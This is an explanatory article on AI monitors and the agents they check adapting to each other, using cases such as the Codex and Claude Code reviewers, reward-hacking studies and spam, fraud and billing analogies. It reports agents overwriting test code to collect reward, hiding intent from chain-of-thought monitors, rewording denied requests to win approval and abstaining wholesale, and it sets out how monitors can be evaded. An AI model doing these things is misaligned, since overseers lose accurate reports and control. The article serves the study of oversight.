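# When Both the Overseer and the Overseen Are Machine Learning Systems

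## How an AI overseer and an AI agent can adapt to each other

Machine learning systems now check much of other machine learning systems' work. One model writes software, answers questions or operates a computer, and a second model scores, flags or blocks the result. The second model's scores shape what the first model learns in training, and in daily use the second model can stop an action before it takes effect. Either model can change in response to the other, so a check that works well when it is introduced may work better or worse a year later.

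OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, writes and runs code for a company's programmers inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer with limited access to files and none to the network. When a task requires an action outside the sandbox, a separate model reads the request and approves or denies it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

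The company in this scene is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose goals the systems should serve. Codex is the *agent*, the machine learning system whose outputs another system checks; researchers call it the *policy* during training. The reviewing model is the *overseer*, a term for any machine learning system that checks an agent. An overseer that scores the quality of an output, often to supply a training reward, is a *judge*. A *monitor* scores how likely an output or action is to be misbehaviour, and an *auditor* decides whether to inspect, flag or certify finished work. Some overseers read only what the agent produces, while others also read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, or use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text.

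### Why the overseer is a machine

People cannot read everything that coding agents write. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer handled more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day. At Anthropic, code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company brought in an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards.

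Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewing model than without it. Checking a change can also take less computation than writing it, because finding a fault usually requires a narrower search. In OpenAI's tests, the code reviewer found a large share of the serious faults in the test set with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, although the set included only faults that people had already identified.

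Human attention also fades. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a company study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the human figure may understate what a careful engineer would catch on a live system. These limitations less easily explain the decline within a session.

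### Two error rates

The *true positive rate* is the share of bad outputs that the overseer flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of good outputs that it flags. If an agent issues 100 dangerous commands and 1,000 harmless ones, and the overseer flags 83 of the dangerous ones and 4 of the harmless ones, the rates are 83% and 0.4%. The other 17 dangerous commands are *silent failures*, bad outputs that the overseer does not flag.

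Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports these rates for an early version of its classifier. The false positive rate comes from 10,000 real actions, but the true positive rate is rough because it comes from only 52 real incidents.

A designer can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed dangerous actions, or the reverse. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. On its own, the filter would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions and block 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower step then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through, raising the missed share to 17%. Where misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real catches even when the false positive rate is small.

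### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Agents of this kind learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a procedure scores the output with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can rarely compute what the principal wants, so developers train on a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for it, such as the share of automatic tests that a piece of code passes. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the principal's goal, or harms it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task in which a small model learned to overwrite the function that ran the tests, so it received the reward for passing without solving the problem.

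Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. They call the difference the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

The gap between the proxy and the true reward causes harm when it varies from one output to the next, because training then favours the outputs that the proxy overrates. If the proxy always equals the true reward plus a constant, it still ranks every output correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

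Economists noticed this problem first. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the original remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

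*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier:

- *Regressional*: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players of middling skill.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads outside the range where measure and goal go together. The tallest people alive may have medical conditions that keep them off the court.
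- *Causal*: the measure and the goal share a cause, so pushing on the measure leaves the goal where it was. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may learn to reward length, and the agent then learns to pad.
- *Adversarial*: the agent actively manipulates the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their own models too weak for this and warned that their results might break down once models were capable of it.

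*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, roughly how often the two differ by a very large amount.

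### How the agent changes

An agent adapts to an overseer most directly when it is trained against the overseer's score. The developer makes the verdict part of the reward, so a bad output that the overseer misses gets more reward than one it catches, and training reinforces whatever produced the missed output. This can happen without the agent reasoning about the overseer. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate, with errors placed at random, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

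A developer can instead keep the overseer out of training and use it only to select among finished models. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are sound, and a test passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. Eighteen sound models and eight unsound ones pass, so a model that passes is sound about 69% of the time. Training on the same test could, in the worst case, teach all 80 unsound models to pass, and a model that passes would then be sound only about 20% of the time, roughly the same as before testing. But a developer who studies each failure and adjusts the next candidate in response is moving from selection towards training.

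Selection also works on single outputs, when a system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. The system can return only what the model already produces, but a larger pool is more likely to contain rare errors. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 will appear in about 1.6% of pools of 16 answers and 63% of pools of 1,000.

An agent can adapt to its overseer within a conversation, without any change to its weights. When the Codex reviewer denies a request, it gives a reason, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable alternative. The same feedback could help an agent find a version of the request that gets approved even though the action is just as risky. OpenAI watches for such gaming and halts a session after repeated denials. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also removes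 the agent's own messages from its classifier's input so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the decision.

The people who run an agent can also change its permissions and instructions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. Such rules leave the agent unchanged but reduce how many of its actions are checked. The classifier in Anthropic's newer mode does not apply the broadest of them. Operators can also revise an agent's standing instructions, by hand or by automatic search. In a production case that Wahi describes, a revised prompt that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did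 not change.

### How the overseer changes

Retraining the overseer fits it to the agent's newer behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an arithmetic game in which the agent could cheat by opening a prohibited file. The researchers used a probe to penalise cheating while training the agent. The original probe became less reliable at some points in training, but a probe refitted to the changed model scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint. This is encouraging for detection, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent then trained against the new probe.

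Developers can adjust an overseer without changing its weights, by giving it a new threshold for flagging actions or new instructions about what to consider. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

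The third option is to replace the overseer with a stronger model. In OpenAI's evaluations, more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and recognising what the user intended. But the same progress usually strengthens the agent too. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer, for example, are the same underlying model given different tasks, so upgrading that model upgrades both.

In *co-adaptation*, the overseer causes the agent to change and the agent causes the overseer to change. Wahi distinguishes this from adaptation to a fixed evaluator, where only the agent changes, because a defence against one may fail against the other. In the Apollo exercise, only the overseer, a classifier, changed, and no agent then learned from the new version.

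### Four results behind a falling flag rate

The principal hopes for real compliance, in which the agent misbehaves less. The agent may instead learn *evasion*, a change that lowers the overseer's accuracy while the misbehaviour continues.

An agent may also start refusing or abstaining, since an agent that attempts nothing makes no mistakes. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw near-universal abstention when they trained a programming model alone, without a learning auditor. Some abstention is useful. In a toy example, the paper values a correct answer at 1.0, an abstention at 0.1 and a silent failure at −1.0. With these values and no auditor, attempting a task is better than abstaining only if the agent is right more than 55% of the time. An agent that abstains from everything also skips any tasks that meet this condition.

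Finally, the overseer may stop checking. If each inspection lowers the overseer's reward and each error it catches raises it, the overseer has little to gain from inspecting a well-behaved agent. Agarwal and colleagues argue that stronger penalties can therefore deter misbehaviour and weaken auditing at the same time.

All four results can lower the number of flags. Let a be the share of tasks the agent attempts, k the share of attempts the overseer inspects, b the share of attempts that are bad, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. If inspection is random, then

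flag rate = a × k × [b × t + (1 − b) × f]

As an agent becomes more compliant, a smaller share of its attempts break the rules (b). If it learns to evade detection, the overseer flags a smaller share of the violations it inspects (t), and if it declines more tasks, it attempts a smaller share of them (a). An overseer that becomes lax inspects a smaller share of attempts (k). In an invented example with 1,000 tasks, the agent starts by attempting every task and breaking the rules in 10% of them. The overseer inspects every attempt, flagging 90% of the violations and 2% of the compliant attempts (f).

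| Result | What changes | Flags | Silent failures | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | 108 | 10 | 900 |
| Real compliance | b falls to 2% | 38 | 2 | 980 |
| Evasion | t falls to 20% | 38 | 80 | 900 |
| Retreat into abstaining | a falls to 35% | 38 | 4 | 315 |
| Overseer stops checking | k falls to 35% | 38 | 69 | 900 |

A principal who sees only the flags cannot tell these rows apart. To do that, the principal also needs a count of refusals and inspections, and someone to label a sample of the unflagged outputs.

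Trębacz and colleagues write that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether OpenAI's model learns to game its own checks. Instead, they compared the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex with its comments on code written by people. Code authors made changes after 46% of the comments on Codex's work and 53% of those on human work, and the team concluded that oversight was not meaningfully weakening. The comparison covers only faults that the reviewer raised, so it could miss an increase in faults it overlooked.

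### The hypothesis of shared blind spots

Wang and colleagues propose the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, a general account of reward hacking based on three forces. The first is compression. An evaluator reduces many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. The second is optimisation, which amplifies this flaw because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score most easily.

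The remaining force is "evaluator-policy co-adaptation", in which developers retrain judges, rewrite instructions and strengthen monitors, then train the agent again under the revised check. Wang and colleagues claim that the two systems often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. Suppose a judge cannot recognise invented citations, and its developers retrain it on answers it scored highly. The agent learns to invent citations, the judge's new training data includes them as examples of good work, and neither system is under any pressure to change.

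The survey cites two studies for its claim that this happens "often", but they are thin evidence. By the survey's own account, Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though the gains shrank over successive rounds. Baker and colleagues found that an agent trained against a monitor of its chain of thought learned to hide its intent while continuing to cheat. The agent evaded its monitor, but the study does not show a retrained overseer settling into the same error. Elsewhere the survey treats joint updating as a remedy, provided that human preference data enters the loop from outside or that the evaluator trains specifically against the agent's exploits.

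The claim is best read as a hypothesis that, over repeated rounds, the overseer's scores and an independent measure of quality will drift apart and stay apart. If retraining keeps bringing them back together, the hypothesis is wrong for that setting. Only cases in which both sides learn can test it directly, but cases in which one side stays fixed show how much of the drift occurs without co-adaptation. In the oldest cases, the overseer checks people, a situation researchers study as strategic classification.

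| Case | Does the checked side learn? | Does the overseer learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, card fraud and medical billing | Yes, people adapt | Yes, operators update the detectors |
| Training against a fixed AI judge | Yes | No |
| Penalties when a monitor flags the agent | Yes | No |
| Monitors that read the agent's reasoning | Yes | No |
| Retraining the overseer on the agent's outputs | Yes | Yes |
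| A solver and an auditor in joint training | Yes | Yes |
| Debate before a weaker judge | Yes | Yes, a critic learns to expose the agent |
| Auditors that share the agent's errors or accept its explanations | No | No |
| AI reviewers of agent records | No | No |

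## Spam, card fraud and medical billing: detectors whose targets adapt

A spam filter monitors people, who can change their messages to get past it. Its operator can then retrain it on the new messages. Banks' card fraud detectors and health insurers' reviews of hospital bills work under similar conditions. These systems have a much longer record than AI overseers of AI agents, and researchers have modelled them mathematically since 2004.

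### Learned spam filters and the spammers' replies

Around 2002, email programs began to use filters that learn from examples, when Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* popularised the method. The operator trains the filter on messages that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and the filter counts how often each word occurs in each group. The standard method, naive Bayes, treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks any message whose total passes a threshold.

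Suppose the word "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. Its weight is ln(10), about 2.3. If "syntax" occurs in 1% of spam and 20% of a linguist's ordinary mail, its weight is ln(0.05), about −3.0. A spammer who adds "syntax" to a message more than cancels the effect of "free".

Spammers soon exploited this arithmetic. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers padded messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Filter makers learned to detect these tricks, and spammers switched to others.

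Padding worked only if the sender knew which words to add. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who had written a popular filter, reported that adding random words got 0.04% of the altered messages through. But when he sent 10,000 messages to a single user and learned which ones arrived, he found a small set of words that could get spam past the filter, an attack that failed if the feedback was cut off.

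*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, studies how a sender can learn enough about a filter to get past it, and gives efficient methods for doing this to filters that add up weights. In spam experiments from 2005, Lowd and Meek also found that retraining stopped every kind of attack they tried, even when the attacker had tampered with the retraining data.

### A game with costs on both sides

Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest between spam filter and spammer as a game. In their experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking an ordinary message, because losing real mail is much worse than seeing an advertisement. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that arrived but lost points for every change, for example 1 point per added word. Without this penalty, the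 spammer could disguise any message completely. In practice, a spammer also won't edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

The spammer's best move is the cheapest disguise that works. Let gap(x) be the amount by which message x exceeds the threshold. Each possible change i has a cost, Wᵢ, and lowers the message's score by some amount, gᵢ. The spammer chooses the set of changes that solves

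minimise Σ Wᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ ≥ gap(x)

and makes the changes only if they cost less than the 20 points a delivery brings. If a message exceeds the threshold by 5, two words with a weight of −3 each are enough, at a cost of 2.

The filter can reply by working backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, it considers every original spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

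P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x whose best disguise is x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message that falls just below the threshold and contains a few conspicuously innocent words now looks suspicious, because many disguised messages end up there. But a message that looks like obvious spam and would have been easy to disguise becomes less suspicious, because a competent spammer would have disguised it.

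Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the number of spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking an ordinary message was 10 points.

| Spammer's strategy | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | Not applicable |
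| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the original filter's true positive rate fell from about 80% to zero. A filter designed to account for the spammer's changes had a rate of about 81% and blocked no legitimate messages, while the original had blocked two. Its true positive rate was only 66% when the spammer used synonyms.

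These results depend on generous assumptions. The spammer was a program that assumed the filter was not anticipating anything, and the filter was given the spammer's exact costs. Lowd and Meek objected to another assumption, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. In each round the simulated spammer learned a new model of the filter from its verdicts, and the filter adapted in turn. The filter's performance never settled and instead swung between two levels. Spammers filled their messages with the most innocent words, which then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent. When spammers dropped them, the words looked innocent again and the cycle restarted. The anticipating filter still did better than an ordinary one in every round.

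The simulation bears on the hypothesis that an overseer and an agent come to share blind spots. Each new filter learned from the previous filter's verdicts, which can make an error permanent, but in this case the errors came and went. However, the spammer had only one tactic and most of the verdicts were correct, so the simulation is weak evidence about more complex settings.

### Strategic classification

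A mail provider wants to stop every spammer, but many of the people who try to impress a college or a bank deserve to succeed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) proposed a model for such cases. Its example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and so selects pupils by the number of books they have at home. Parents can then improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

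In this model, a person with features x sees the classifier f and moves to the features x′ that give the highest benefit after costs:

x′ = the z that maximises b × f(z) − c(x, z)

Here f(z) is 1 if the classifier accepts features z and 0 if it rejects them, b is the value of acceptance, and c(x, z) is the cost of moving from x to z. The designer wants the classifier's decision on x′ to match what the person deserved at x.

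The designer commits to a classifier first, and people then respond to it. Economists call this a *Stackelberg*, or leader-follower, game. A good designer chooses the classifier that works best after people have responded, even though it may work poorly on people who don't change their behavior.

Suppose people are qualified if their starting score is 5 or more. They gain 1 unit from being accepted and lose 2 units for each point they add to their score, which doesn't make them any more qualified. People will add up to 0.5 points to get accepted, assuming that those who would exactly break even also do so. With a cut-off of 5, everyone who starts at 4.5 or above gets in, including unqualified people between 4.5 and 5. With a cut-off of 5.5, only people who start at 5 or above get in, so the rule admits everyone who is qualified and no one else.

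But the higher cut-off burdens honest people. A person with a score of 5.2 must now spend 0.6 to pass, and a person at 5 must spend the whole value of acceptance. If people are spread evenly between 5 and 5.5, they spend an average of 0.5 each to prove that they qualify.

The designer must also know the cost of moving. If a new tool halves that cost to 1 per point, people can move a full point, and the cut-off of 5.5 again admits everyone from 4.5 up. The designer then has to raise the cut-off to 6 to admit only those who start at 5 or above, and qualified people who start between 5 and 6 must bear the cost of reaching it.

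Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They judged some features hard for a spammer to change. For example, a message that advertises a website loses its purpose without the link. Other features, such as the number of words or capital letters, are easy to change. Their classifier gave better results than a standard one even when people gamed it only a little and the researchers' estimates of the difficulty of changing features were partly wrong. The researchers calculated the spammers' responses rather than observing them, and called their difficulty estimates "rather arbitrary".

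Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for finding the best classifier when costs have a convenient structure, such as the price of extra books, but showed that for general costs even a good approximation is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result, showing that under a similar assumption no efficient method can always find even a locally best classifier, one that small changes cannot improve.

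### When adaptation is improvement

In the worked example, people raised their scores without changing anything else about themselves. If those between 4.5 and 5 had instead studied until they really reached 5, the lower cut-off would have been right. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it.

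In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating is the better use of time. If both count equally, studying is better, because an hour of it adds 4 points in total and an hour of either shortcut adds 3.

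The general condition for this classroom is

(gain on the test from study ÷ gain from cheating) + (gain on homework from study ÷ gain from copying) ≥ 1

With the numbers above, the sum is about 1.33, and the teacher can choose weights that make study the best option. If each shortcut brought 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks would lead a student who cared only about the grade to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that whenever some reasonable rule can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

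Studying works in this example because it raises both marks at once, so a second measure can help even if people can game it as easily as the first. People close to the cut-off may still be hard to persuade to improve. In a theoretical model, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that they prefer easy manipulation with an uncertain result to harder improvement with a certain one.

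Keeping the rule secret is a common alternative, but neither Hardt and colleagues nor Kleinberg and Raghavan consider it reliable. Outsiders can learn much about a rule by watching its decisions, and people with inside knowledge gain an advantage.

### Penalties outside the classifier

A lender that finds a feature easy to fake can give it less weight, but honest applicants lose if the feature was useful. The lender can also check some applications and punish fakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, added such audits to the model. The price of faking a feature becomes

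cost of faking + probability of detection × loss if caught

In their example, a loan is worth 1 to the applicant. Earning a credential costs 0.6, faking income costs 0.3 and faking a report of assets costs 0.2. An applicant who gets caught ends up 2 points worse off than one who gets the loan. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking assets is 0.3, so the applicant fakes them. With the same classifier but a 40% chance of detection, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The switch comes at 20%, where both options cost 0.6.

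Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so in this model welfare is highest when the audit rate is just enough to deter faking. The applicant's choice depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare checks with severe penalties can deter faking as well as frequent checks with mild ones. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer the rare checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the frequent ones. The model assumes that people know the audit rate in advance, unlike an inspection game, in which each side must anticipate the other's choice.

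### Card fraud: late and selective labels

A card issuer's detector scores each payment, and investigators check the highest-scoring ones. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied this arrangement with an industry partner in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), using more than 75 million transactions from three years. Fraud is rare. In a public sample of European card payments associated with the same research group, about 0.17% of transactions (492 of 284,807) are fraudulent.

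The data also drift, because customers' habits change with the season and fraudsters change their tactics. Standard methods for handling drift give recent data more weight. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that such methods account for data that change over time, but not for data that change in response to the detector. Fraudsters choose new tactics to target the detector's weak points, so last month's data may contain few examples of next month's fraud.

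Labels are also a problem, because some arrive late and the early ones are unrepresentative. For example, a hypothetical card issuer handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Investigators check 100 alerts and find 60 frauds. The other 140 come to light only when cardholders dispute the charges, say 30 days later. Until then, the issuer has labels only for payments that the detector flagged, and 60% of those are fraudulent, compared with 0.2% of all payments.

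Suppose fraudsters adopt a new method and use it for 50 payments a day, all of which score too low to cause an alert. About 1,500 of these payments go through before the first dispute arrives. Nightly retraining on the investigated alerts does not help, since none of those alerts involves the new method. Random checks help little because the new method accounts for only one payment in 2,000. An issuer that uses 10 of its 100 daily checks on random payments will need about 200 days, on average, to find a single case. Cardholders' disputes arrive much sooner, and they don't depend on what the detector flagged.

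Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend training one detector on investigators' results and another on the labels that arrive later, then combining their scores. In their tests, the combination gave more accurate alerts than a single detector trained on all the data.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use a model to estimate how much a firm loses by learning only from the cases it audits. They measure the firm's total shortfall over T rounds against the best audit policy it could have chosen with full information. The shortfall grows in proportion to √T if applicants' gains from faking vary smoothly, and to T^(2/3) if many applicants have exactly the same gain. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464, both far below 10,000, so the firm learns in both cases, but more slowly when many applicants have the same gain.

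### Medical billing: AI on both sides

American insurers pay for most hospital stays by category, and a stay with complications falls into a more expensive category than one without, so a single extra diagnosis can raise the bill. *Upcoding* means billing for a more serious condition than the patient's record supports. Many hospitals now use AI tools that turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes, and others that search the notes for diagnoses to bill. Insurers use AI to review the resulting claims, and some automatically pay for a cheaper category than the one billed, which hospitals call *downcoding*.

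The most detailed measurements come from the insurers. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of hospital stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others.

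They then examined anaemia after childbirth, which can require a blood transfusion. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an especially large increase and judged that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

The increase in coding is well documented, but its cause is less clear. The researchers chose the hospitals because their numbers had grown, and those hospitals started below the others, which recorded anaemia in 7.9% of maternity stays. Some of the rise could come from hospitals correcting earlier under-reporting, though this does not easily explain why they ended well above the rest. Mild anaemia may not need a transfusion. The audit covered one extreme case, and the auditor was an insurer with money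 at stake. The study did not measure which hospitals used AI. The researchers infer a link from the timing, but they also cite earlier research that found similar increases from 2012 to 2019, before these tools were common.

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) linked an estimated $942 million in extra costs over two years to hospitals' use of AI coding tools, with no matching increase in treatment, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The companies that sell the tools reply that the tools correct years of under-documentation. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes the association's Razia Hashmi, who accepted that some of the new coding may be correct but added that "the likelihood that this is technology-enabled upcoding is higher, in my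 view". BCBSA also gives a nationwide estimate of about $2.3 billion, which it says "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. Both estimates come from one side of the dispute and rest on the same uncertain link to AI.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls such claims unsubstantiated. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. It reports that a standard index of illness severity among hospital patients rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. That index relies on coded diagnoses, so upcoding would also raise it. AHA also complains that insurers reduce payments automatically without reading the medical record. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that hospitals believe insurers have the advantage, while the insurers' study suggests the opposite.

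The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which represents neither hospitals nor insurers, brought both together with technology companies and federal agencies in January 2026. Its report, *Administrative AI* (2026), cites studies in which coding intensity rose after hospitals adopted AI note-taking, and adds that such coding would raise costs even if every new diagnosis were accurate. Insurers have begun to respond with across-the-board payment reductions, whose effect is still unknown. These reductions also affect hospitals that code accurately, much as the higher cut-off in the worked example burdened people who were already qualified.

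PHTI found a similar contest over prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of a treatment before it is given. Hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply. Each round costs the two sides an estimated $60 to $80 in total. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the AI was included. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites company projections that AI will save the insurer UnitedHealth nearly $1 billion in 2026 and the hospital company HCA about $400 million. Some of these savings could come at the other side's expense.

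Selective labels affect insurers too. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, patients or providers appeal 12% of denied requests, and 82% of those appeals succeed, so reviewers overturn about 10% of all denials. They don't review the 88% of denials that nobody appeals, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be close to 10% or much higher.

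Outside penalties also apply here, to both industries. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, which gives insurers their own reason to exaggerate how sick their members are. AHA cites Aetna's March 2026 agreement to pay $117.7 million in a Justice Department settlement over such allegations, and a lawsuit Massachusetts filed against UnitedHealthcare in May. Courts and prosecutors can demand records that a claims model is never given.

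### Why these defences may not work on trained agents

Spam filters stayed useful partly because spammers can't hide some signals without losing money. A spammer who removes the link, for example, loses the sale. An agent in training loses nothing by disguising its behavior, however elaborately, unless the developer adds a penalty. The developer can, however, look for results that the agent can produce only by doing the work, such as a program that passes tests the agent has never seen. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition also applies to agents, so a developer can combine several scores that honest work raises together and that a shortcut raises only one at a time.

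Fast retraining also helped, but filter operators had time to retrain because spammers got little feedback. Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to learn how to reach one user. An agent that trains against an overseer gets a score for every output, often many thousands of scores before anyone retrains the overseer. However, the developer controls the schedule and can pause the agent's training while retraining the overseer.

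Penalties work on people because people can anticipate them. Auditing a few tax returns can deter many other filers from cheating. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning, however, adjusts to the penalties it has received. If an overseer inspects one attempt in 10,000 and the agent cheats 1,000 times during training, there is about a 90% chance that it never receives the penalty, however severe. Rare checks with heavy fines can deter an informed person as well as frequent checks with light fines, but they are less effective against such an agent. A capable agent that reads about the audit policy might respond more like a person.

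Card issuers also hear from cardholders, who notice false charges and complain. Many errors by AI agents have no such victim to report them. A subtle fault in a program or an invented source in a long document may go unnoticed for years, and the overseer then gets no later label showing that it missed the error.

In other respects, the developer of an AI agent has advantages over a bank. The developer can, to some extent, read the agent's plans, restore it to an earlier state and train it to be honest, none of which a bank can do with a fraudster. The agent also has no incentive to commit fraud until training gives it one. The developer can even leave the overseer unchanged while the agent trains against it, whereas the operator of a spam filter has to keep updating it as spammers adapt.

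## Training an agent against a fixed AI judge

In the simplest case, the developer trains the agent to get high scores from a judge that stays fixed throughout training. No monitor reduces the reward, and no critic gives the judge arguments to consider. Because the judge doesn't change, any growing gap between its scores and real quality must come from the agent's learning.

### The overoptimisation curve

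Observing this drift requires a measure of quality that the agent never trains on. Human labels were too expensive for large experiments in 2022, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large judge with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers were the training data for smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The study then optimised an agent against each small judge and scored the results with the large one.

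One method was best-of-n sampling, which returns whichever of n answers the small judge scores highest. A larger n moves the system's answers further from those of the starting model. The *KL divergence* measures this distance. It is zero when the two give every answer with the same probability, and for best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's quality counts as zero, then

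true quality = d × (a − b × d)

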